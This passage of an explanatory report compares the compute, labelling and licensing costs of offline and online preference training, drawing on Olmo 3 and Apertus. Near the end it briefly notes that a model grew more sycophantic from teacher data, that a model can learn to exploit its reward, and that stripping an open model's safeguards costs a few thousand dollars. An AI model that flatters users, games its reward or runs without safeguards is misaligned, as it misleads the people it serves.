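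Labelling Tülu 3's data with models cost Ai2 $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt, and Specalign's model-labelled pairs cost about four cents each. The blog post's title claims an 11-fold saving from model labels, which would put each label at about six cents. Four cents is between a seventh and a seventeenth of the price of a human label. Delta learning has no labelling cost, and a developer who uses an open reward model pays only for the computation.

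### GPU hours for DPO and reinforcement learning

The gap in GPU hours between the two stages varied widely across the Olmo 3 models. The table shows the hours Morrison and colleagues recorded for the final runs.

| Model | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

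The ratios show how much each stage adds to the total, but they do not compare two ways of doing the same job, because reinforcement learning came after DPO, used different prompts and had different aims. The difference in energy is even larger, since chips draw about 600 watts when generating responses and 272 to 361 watts when running DPO. For the 7B Instruct model, reinforcement learning used 28 times as much energy as DPO.

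The 32B Think model's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs come to about 113,000 GPU hours, or $226,000. That is more than the 95,900 hours in the table, perhaps because the 21 days include interruptions.

DPO also needs fewer chips at once. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a full pass of DPO over Olmo 3's Instruct preference data on eight GPUs, the number in a single server. If the job takes 225 GPU hours, it would finish in just over a day.

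*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* gives a more even comparison, because all its runs used the same small policy, the same prompts and four A6000 GPUs. Offline DPO took 0.92 hours. DP3O, which softens labels with a reward model, took 1.55 hours, and three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67. Fitting a reward model and scoring the existing pairs therefore added about 0.6 hours. Iterative DPO also needs a reward model, so most of its further 1.1 hours probably went on generating and ranking eight responses per prompt.

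Training with refreshed data took only about three times as long as offline DPO here. The dialogues were short, and the policy generated its responses in three large batches. The time for offline DPO excludes the time needed to produce the original responses and labels, which already existed.

### Why generation dominates the cost of online training

Training on an existing response is fast because the chip can process all the response's tokens in parallel. The model has to write a new response one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, so it spends far more time moving data than calculating. When Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 7B model, the chips achieved about 43% of their maximum rate of calculation. In a test of their reinforcement learning system, the chips that generated responses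 achieved 1%, even after the team had made generation much faster.

Generating many responses together raises total output, because each reading of the weights can serve all of them. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that when a machine writes 256 responses at once, each grows half as fast as a single response would alone, so total output is 128 times as high. A developer making an offline dataset can keep the machine full until the last few responses of the whole job. In a simple online system, the machine empties before every update, because training cannot start until the longest response is finished.

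The waste depends on how much the lengths vary. Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If every batch has to wait for a response of the maximum length, the share of capacity lost is

$$\frac{32{,}000-14{,}628}{32{,}000}\approx 54\%.$$

Even without that waste, generation was the bottleneck. In one representative run, each update took 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 seconds of training. The 32B Think model's run used 20 eight-GPU machines for generation and eight for training. Lanchantin and colleagues, who experimented with an 8B model that does not reason at length, used only eight H200 GPUs for generation and 32 for training. The cost of online training therefore depends heavily on response length.

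### Asynchronous sampling

Asynchronous systems reduce the waiting by generating and training at the same time on separate chips. The trainer uses responses as they become ready, while the generators continue with the rest. Ettinger and colleagues combined this with two other techniques. Continuous batching replaces each finished response with a new one, so the batch stays full. In-flight updates load new weights into the generators without waiting for them to finish their current responses.

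The effect of each change was measured on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, an older chip than the H100. A second machine of the same kind did the training.

| System | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2's system | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better use of the processor's threads as well | 1,358 |
| With in-flight updates as well | 2,949 |

The final system was 3.3 times as fast as the first, and in-flight updates made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning for the 7B Think model originally took about 15 days. Repeating it with the newer system took six days and gave similar results. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the same bottleneck in training another reasoning model, whose developers also addressed it with continuous batching and in-flight updates.

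Asynchronous training has its own drawbacks. It needs enough chips to generate responses and train at the same time, and the software described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) will not start a fully asynchronous run if the two jobs share GPUs. Some responses are out of date by the time the trainer can use them. *Motif 3* (2026) discards any that are more than one update old, which wastes the computation used to generate them. Work can also pile up on some generating machines while others are underused, a problem that *TAILROLL* tries to fix.

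None of these techniques reduces the number of tokens the policy has to generate. A longer sync interval makes the work easier to schedule, but it reduces the number of tokens only if the developer trains on the same responses more than once.

One way to write fewer is to choose the prompts first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), sort prompts into groups and have the policy answer a few from each. Their method then favours the groups with the highest values of

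$$\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

where the policy still finds the rejected response relatively likely. It also returns to neglected groups from time to time, to keep the data varied.

They tested this with three rounds of DPO on Llama-3-8B. Using every prompt took 19.8 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations) and gave an average score of 42.4% on nine benchmarks. Their method used 30% of the prompts in each round and reached 42.8% with 6.0 exaFLOPs. A random 30% took about the same compute but reached only 39.3%. Answering every prompt and then keeping the best 30% of the pairs took 10.8 exaFLOPs, nearly half of it spent on responses that they never trained on. The time saved is probably greater than these figures suggest, because generating responses uses a chip's computing capacity so poorly.

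### The search for a recipe

Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU hours of training for Olmo 3, of which 82.2% went to development rather than final runs. Development included failed runs and tests of settings and data. The table divides the total by stage.

| Stage | GPU hours | Share of total | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 48.9% | 68.5% |
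| Further pretraining and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,054 | 29.8% | 97.5% |
| SFT | 299,635 | 3.6% | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,269 | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 16.9% | 91.8% |

In total, DPO cost about 35 times as much as its final runs, while reinforcement learning cost about 12 times as much as its own. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of Lambert's textbook, similarly estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. According to the appendix, Tülu 3 required on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations with 7B models.

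Despite DPO's higher multiple, all the DPO work on Olmo 3, including every experiment, used fewer GPU hours than the final reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model alone. Reinforcement learning took too much time and compute for Ettinger and colleagues to test all the datasets and algorithms they were considering. They often judged a dataset by the first 500 to 1,000 updates and tried new algorithms on mathematics alone. They then reused the data mixture they had developed for the 7B model to train the 32B model.

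The cost of engineering is harder to estimate, and neither account of Olmo 3 gives a figure for wages. Speeding up generation took considerable effort, and the first version of continuous batching was slower than the method it replaced. Checking answers to coding problems required a cloud service because some tests needed more memory than the team's own machines had. An unstable computing cluster also delayed offline training, so a set of DPO runs that should have taken about 18 hours took several days. Similar problems used up at least one of the roughly five days of reinforcement learning for the first 32B Think model.

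### GPU hours spent on synthetic data

The 8.34 million GPU hours do not include making the synthetic data, which took about 4.9 million more on the Frontier supercomputer. These 4.9 million hours covered preference pairs, SFT examples and filtering the reinforcement learning prompts, but Morrison and colleagues do not say how much went to each. The SFT examples probably took much more than the preference pairs, because the Think models had over ten times as many of them. The filtering hours count toward the online route, since filtering involves generating eight responses to each prompt and removing the prompts that are already easy for the policy.

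GPU hours on Frontier are not comparable with H100 hours either, because Frontier uses AMD's MI250X chips and Morrison and colleagues count each half of a chip as a separate GPU. Each half draws about 200 watts, a third of what an H100 draws for similar work.

Even so, producing the preference pairs may have taken more compute than training on them. If only 2% of the Frontier hours went to the pairs, that would be about 97,000 hours on these slower chips, compared with 67,269 H100 hours for all the DPO training. Counting only the GPU hours for DPO can therefore understate the compute the offline route needs, especially when the responses contain long reasoning.

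### A budget for 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer wants to align an 8B model with 100,000 prompts. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- An H100 costs $2 per hour.
- Responses average 500 tokens, and each prompt yields one preference pair, which the policy trains on once.
- Each GPU generates 369 tokens per second, an eighth of the rate that Olmo 3's improved system reached on eight A100s. This is probably pessimistic for short responses on newer chips.
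- DPO takes 99 GPU hours. This scales Olmo 3 7B Instruct's 225 hours to an 8B model and 100,000 pairs, assuming that its dataset contained 259,922 pairs, the number listed for a similar model in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).
- A person's label costs $0.30 to $0.67 and a paid judge's label costs $0.04. In both cases, the dataset has two responses per prompt, written by models of about 8B parameters.
- Where a reward model provides the labels, the policy writes eight responses per prompt, and an existing open reward model with 8B parameters picks the best and worst.
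- Scoring those eight responses takes another 99 GPU hours. It requires eight forward passes, in which a network reads a response once. DPO on one pair costs about the same, because each of its two responses needs a forward pass through the policy, a backward pass worth two forward ones, and a forward pass through the reference model.
- Fully online training leaves the GPUs idle half the time, and the other methods keep them busy.

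The last column assumes the developer needs 20 full runs to find good settings. The offline methods reuse one dataset for all 20 runs, while iterative and online DPO generate new responses for each.

| Method | Labels | GPU hours for one run | Cost of one run | Cost of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | $30,000–67,000 | 174 | $30,300–67,300 | $34,100–71,100 |
| Offline DPO, paid judge | $4,000 | 174 | $4,300 | $8,100 |
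| Offline DPO, delta pairs | None | 174 | $350 | $4,100 |
| Offline DPO, own responses and open reward model | None | 500 | $1,000 | $4,800 |
| Iterative DPO, open reward model | None | 500 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Online DPO, open reward model | None | 1,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 |

The cost of a single run depends much more on where the labels come from than on when the policy writes its responses. A developer with a good open reward model can run online DPO for half the price of an offline dataset labelled by a paid judge. If no suitable reward model exists, the developer has to buy labels to train one, which removes much of the saving.

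The offline route saves the most money when the developer repeats the training. With an open reward model, 20 online runs cost about eight times as much as 20 offline runs on the policy's own responses. A paid judge would add at least $4,000 to each online run, or at least $80,000 in total. The offline saving shrinks if the experiments also change the data. Generating and scoring a new set of the policy's own responses for each of the 20 offline runs would raise their total cost to $20,000, the same as for iterative DPO.

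The full reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 7B Instruct used nearly four times as many GPU hours as the estimate for online DPO, although its prompts and training method were different. The table leaves out wages, evaluation, and the quality of the resulting policies.

Long reasoning would change the budget most. If responses averaged 10,000 tokens instead of 500, generating eight per prompt would take about 6,000 GPU hours instead of 300. Generation would then cost $12,000 per run, excluding idle time. An offline dataset with two such responses per prompt would cost about $3,000 to generate, and the developer would pay for it only once.

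## Whether offline data lowers the barrier for smaller organisations

A group that trains on stored preference pairs doesn't have to hire labellers or run a system that generates responses and trains on them at the same time. If another organisation has published suitable pairs, the group doesn't have to generate any responses either. Delta learning also reduces the work of making new pairs, because small open models can generate them and nobody has to judge them. When Geng and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data with a 3-billion-parameter model as the stronger generator, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

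How far this lowers the barrier depends on what else the group has to supply, and on whose models wrote the data.

### A non-profit and a national project

The best-documented cases come from organisations that are much smaller than the leading AI companies but not tiny. Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo 3, used up to 1,024 H100s for pretraining and 256 for post-training (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). It offers the resulting preference pairs for download without licence restrictions, as Ettinger and colleagues announced in November 2025.

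Apertus 1.5 reused part of that dataset. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre lead the project, which has a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors. Xu and colleagues kept most of Ai2's prompts but discarded every response and label. They then had 24 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answer each prompt. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored every answer separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

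Producing the project's 245,898 preference pairs took about 6.2 million responses and 25 million judgements. A group without a supercomputer could hardly have done this, but it can now download both the pairs and the full pool of scored responses.

The table compares the alignment runs behind the released Apertus models, which used machines with four GPUs each. The 8B model's charter training is a short final stage in which a judge suggests how a response could better follow the project's published principles. The policy then learns to respond as it would have with that advice in the prompt.

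| Run | GPUs in use at once | Responses generated during training | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, offline DPO | 64 | None | – |
| 70B, online DPO | 576 | 1.9 million | Under 7,000 |
| 8B, online DPO | 96 | 2.9 million | Under 1,200 |
| 8B, charter training | 128 | 120,000 | 256 |

At 70 billion parameters, offline training used one-ninth as many GPUs as online training, which matters to a group that can rent only a few machines. Together, the two stages raised the 70B model's average score from 55.3% to 61.2%.

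The 8B model is a less favourable case for offline data. Its released version used online DPO and no offline pairs, and preference training raised its average from 49.3% to 54.8%. The online run also generated fewer than half as many responses as the offline dataset required, all of them from an 8B model. Making the offline data almost certainly took more computation than the whole online run. Offline training therefore takes little computation mainly for organisations that reuse a dataset or make one with a few small models.

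### What a dataset does not supply

Preference pairs are useless without a capable base model. All of Olmo 3's DPO work, including experiments, took less than 1% of the project's GPU hours, while pretraining and its supporting experiments took most of the rest. A free preference dataset would have saved Ai2 very little of the total.

A group that starts from someone else's model avoids that expense but still has to find settings that work. Xu and colleagues tried 60 combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and batch size for offline DPO on the previous Apertus 8B model, and tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks. The ten best combinations scored within half a point of each other, which might suggest that the choice hardly matters.

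It mattered more when they switched to a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Six of the 16 combinations they first tried brought no improvement, while the best gained 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for standard DPO. At the highest learning rate, only the strongest of the four penalties helped.

A newcomer can copy the best-performing combination instead of repeating the search. Xu and colleagues later used it unchanged on the 70B model, where it raised the average score. They had to soften the online settings that had worked best at 8B. Published settings may save a small team as much work as published data. One successful transfer is weak evidence, though, and a team with an unusual model or task will probably still need to run some trials of its own.

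Evaluations are harder to reuse from other organisations, because public benchmarks cover general abilities and only the developer knows what the model has to do in a particular product. Without its own tests, a developer could miss a loss like the one in the model that Yuan trained on company filings, which dropped 30 points at sorting queries, a task that its preference data did not cover.

### Permission to use another model's outputs

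Several of the datasets described so far relied on proprietary models as judges. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 data and GPT-4.1 labelled part of the Olmo 3 data. A small developer who buys responses or labels from a provider needs to know whether the contract permits distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

The main providers accept distillation as a technique but object to its unauthorised use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. It accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

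OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) similarly defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. A judge model's score is also an output, so a developer who buys only labels from a proprietary model has as much reason to check the terms as one who buys whole responses.

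These campaigns were far larger than anything a small alignment project needs. Labelling 100,000 pairs with one request each would take about 0.6% as many exchanges as Anthropic counted. But defences built against large campaigns can still limit what small developers can collect. The campaign OpenAI described targeted "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Both companies also have a commercial interest in making their models hard to imitate.

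Developers can also lose access if a provider suspects them of breaking its rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows Anthropic to limit or terminate access in such cases, whether developers use its models directly or through a cloud company. An online run that sends every new response to a proprietary judge would stop if the developer lost access to that judge. A developer with a stored dataset would still have the labels, although not necessarily the right to train on them.

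Organisations can avoid much of this by using open models whose licences allow training on the outputs. Apertus used open models both to write and to judge responses.

### Dependence on Qwen

The open models used to generate offline preference data are often Qwen models. The shares that Xu and colleagues list for each model add up to about 76% of the chosen responses in the Apertus offline data for Qwen models, and about 20% for models from the French company Mistral. The Qwen model that judged the responses had written 21.6% of the chosen ones, so Xu and colleagues cannot rule out that it favoured its own responses. Olmo 3's delta pairs came entirely from two Qwen models. Apertus's preference data relies heavily on one provider, although Apertus presents open public models as an alternative to "dependence on a few providers".

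American lawmakers have begun to treat reliance on Chinese models as a security problem. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says companies choose them because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies have an adequate alternative to costly or proprietary domestic models, and concluded that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance.

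The terms for using open-weight models may be getting worse. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models later could take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

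That warning concerns models that companies run in their products. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites Airbnb, which uses a customised Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and DoorDash, which estimates that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. A developer who uses Qwen only to write preference pairs is less tied to it, because nobody can withdraw the pairs or the downloaded weights, and the next dataset can come from a different teacher.

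The teacher model's behaviour is a more lasting concern. The committees found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Training data can carry such differences into a new model, much as Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after learning from Qwen's responses. A list of the models a company runs would not include a teacher used only to generate training data. Still, the Olmo experiments traced the sycophancy to the contrast between two teachers. That is not evidence of deliberate influence, and teachers from any country could differ in the same way.

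In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI state that Alibaba used large-scale distillation of American models to improve Qwen. A small developer who chooses Qwen to avoid proprietary outputs may therefore still be relying on them indirectly. It is unclear how this affects the developer's own rights.

Alternatives to Chinese open models are improving, and legislation may help. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Preference training may also work without the best available teacher. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.52 out of 5 from the Apertus judge, close to the best Qwen model's 4.69, even though the judge was a Qwen model.

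A developer with two models of its own could make preference pairs without depending on another provider. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 50,000 prompts. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, and a good external dataset can bring a much larger one.

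### When shared datasets go out of date

A published dataset stays fixed as the models that people train on it improve. Apertus 1.5 appeared 11 months after Olmo 3, and its developers replaced all of Ai2's responses. By then, better responses were easy to find. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in Olmo's delta pairs, received an average score of 4.43 from the Apertus judge. Five other models in the pool scored higher, and a Qwen model an eighth of its size scored 4.38.

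Falling costs help small developers because a replacement dataset can be cheaper than the original. A dataset's age also matters less than how its responses compare with the policy's. A weak model can still learn from old responses, and a developer can compare them with the policy's own before deciding whether to replace them.

Publishing the whole pool, as Apertus did, should keep the data useful for longer, because a later developer can build different pairs from the same 24 responses without generating anything. The scores may stop being useful before the responses do, since about 87% of the chosen responses score at least 4.9 out of 5 and the labels are therefore little help in identifying the best of the excellent responses. A developer with a much stronger policy would probably need a new judge as well as new responses.

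### Cheaper online training

Online training is becoming more accessible too. The Apertus project ran its online DPO on a modified version of verl, an open reinforcement learning library, and published the modifications. Ai2 has released its training code, including the changes that sped up its reinforcement learning.

The Apertus figures suggest that a small online run can be cheap. At the $2 per GPU hour used in the earlier budget, online DPO for the 8B model on about 243,000 prompts would cost less than $2,400, including the judge. That is less than the earlier estimate for an offline run on 100,000 pairs with a paid judge. The charter training, in which the policy also writes its own responses, would cost about $500. Neither figure includes earlier failed runs and tests.

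Software does not remove the need for experienced engineers. The Apertus team had the support of a national supercomputing centre and still ran into problems besides the programming error that kept new weights from the generator. Charter training seemed to harm the 70B model's mathematics, so the team left it out of the release, and later discovered that two stages had used inconsistent tokenizer settings. During reinforcement learning, the servers that ran the model's tools became a bottleneck, and the team dropped the tool-use prompts. Offline training avoids the generator error and the tool bottleneck, since it has no generator to update and no tools to call.

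A hosted training service can take over part of this work. The customer supplies prompts and a way to score responses, and the provider runs the GPUs and software. Thinking Machines Lab announced one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. If a provider filled idle GPU time with other customers' jobs, the underlying cost of an online run in the earlier budget would fall by about half, before the provider's margin.

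Hosting doesn't change the number of responses each run has to generate, so twenty online runs would still cost about four times as much as twenty offline runs on one stored dataset. The customer also still has to choose a good reward and notice when the model has learned to exploit it. Cheaper hosting will probably reduce the engineering advantage of offline training more than its advantage in repeated experiments.

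### Three kinds of organisation

Offline data helps most when an organisation is adapting an existing model. The base model is free or cheap, the desired change is often narrow, and a single server may be enough. Specalign's pairs, for example, cost less than $30 per set of rules. A company adapting a model that is already well aligned may gain more from the model's own responses than from a public dataset, but it can generate and score those responses once and still train offline.

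People can also use low-cost adaptation to undo alignment. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model costs a few thousand dollars in computation.

For organisations that train their own mid-sized models, as Ai2 and the Apertus project do, offline data makes the last stage easier but does little to make the whole project affordable. Anyone who can pretrain such a model already has enough GPUs for some online training. Offline data mainly lets these organisations test many datasets and settings before committing to expensive runs. Both projects used offline DPO alongside online training for at least some of their models.

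Offline preference data changes much less for frontier companies, which can already pay for labels and large online runs and by definition have few stronger teacher models to learn from. Distillation can help a company catch up, and the NSA, CISA and FBI credit it with shortening Chinese developers' timelines and reducing their costs. Those developers' distillation campaigns extracted billions of tokens, including reasoning, so they are evidence about large-scale copying of abilities rather than about training on a few hundred thousand preference pairs.
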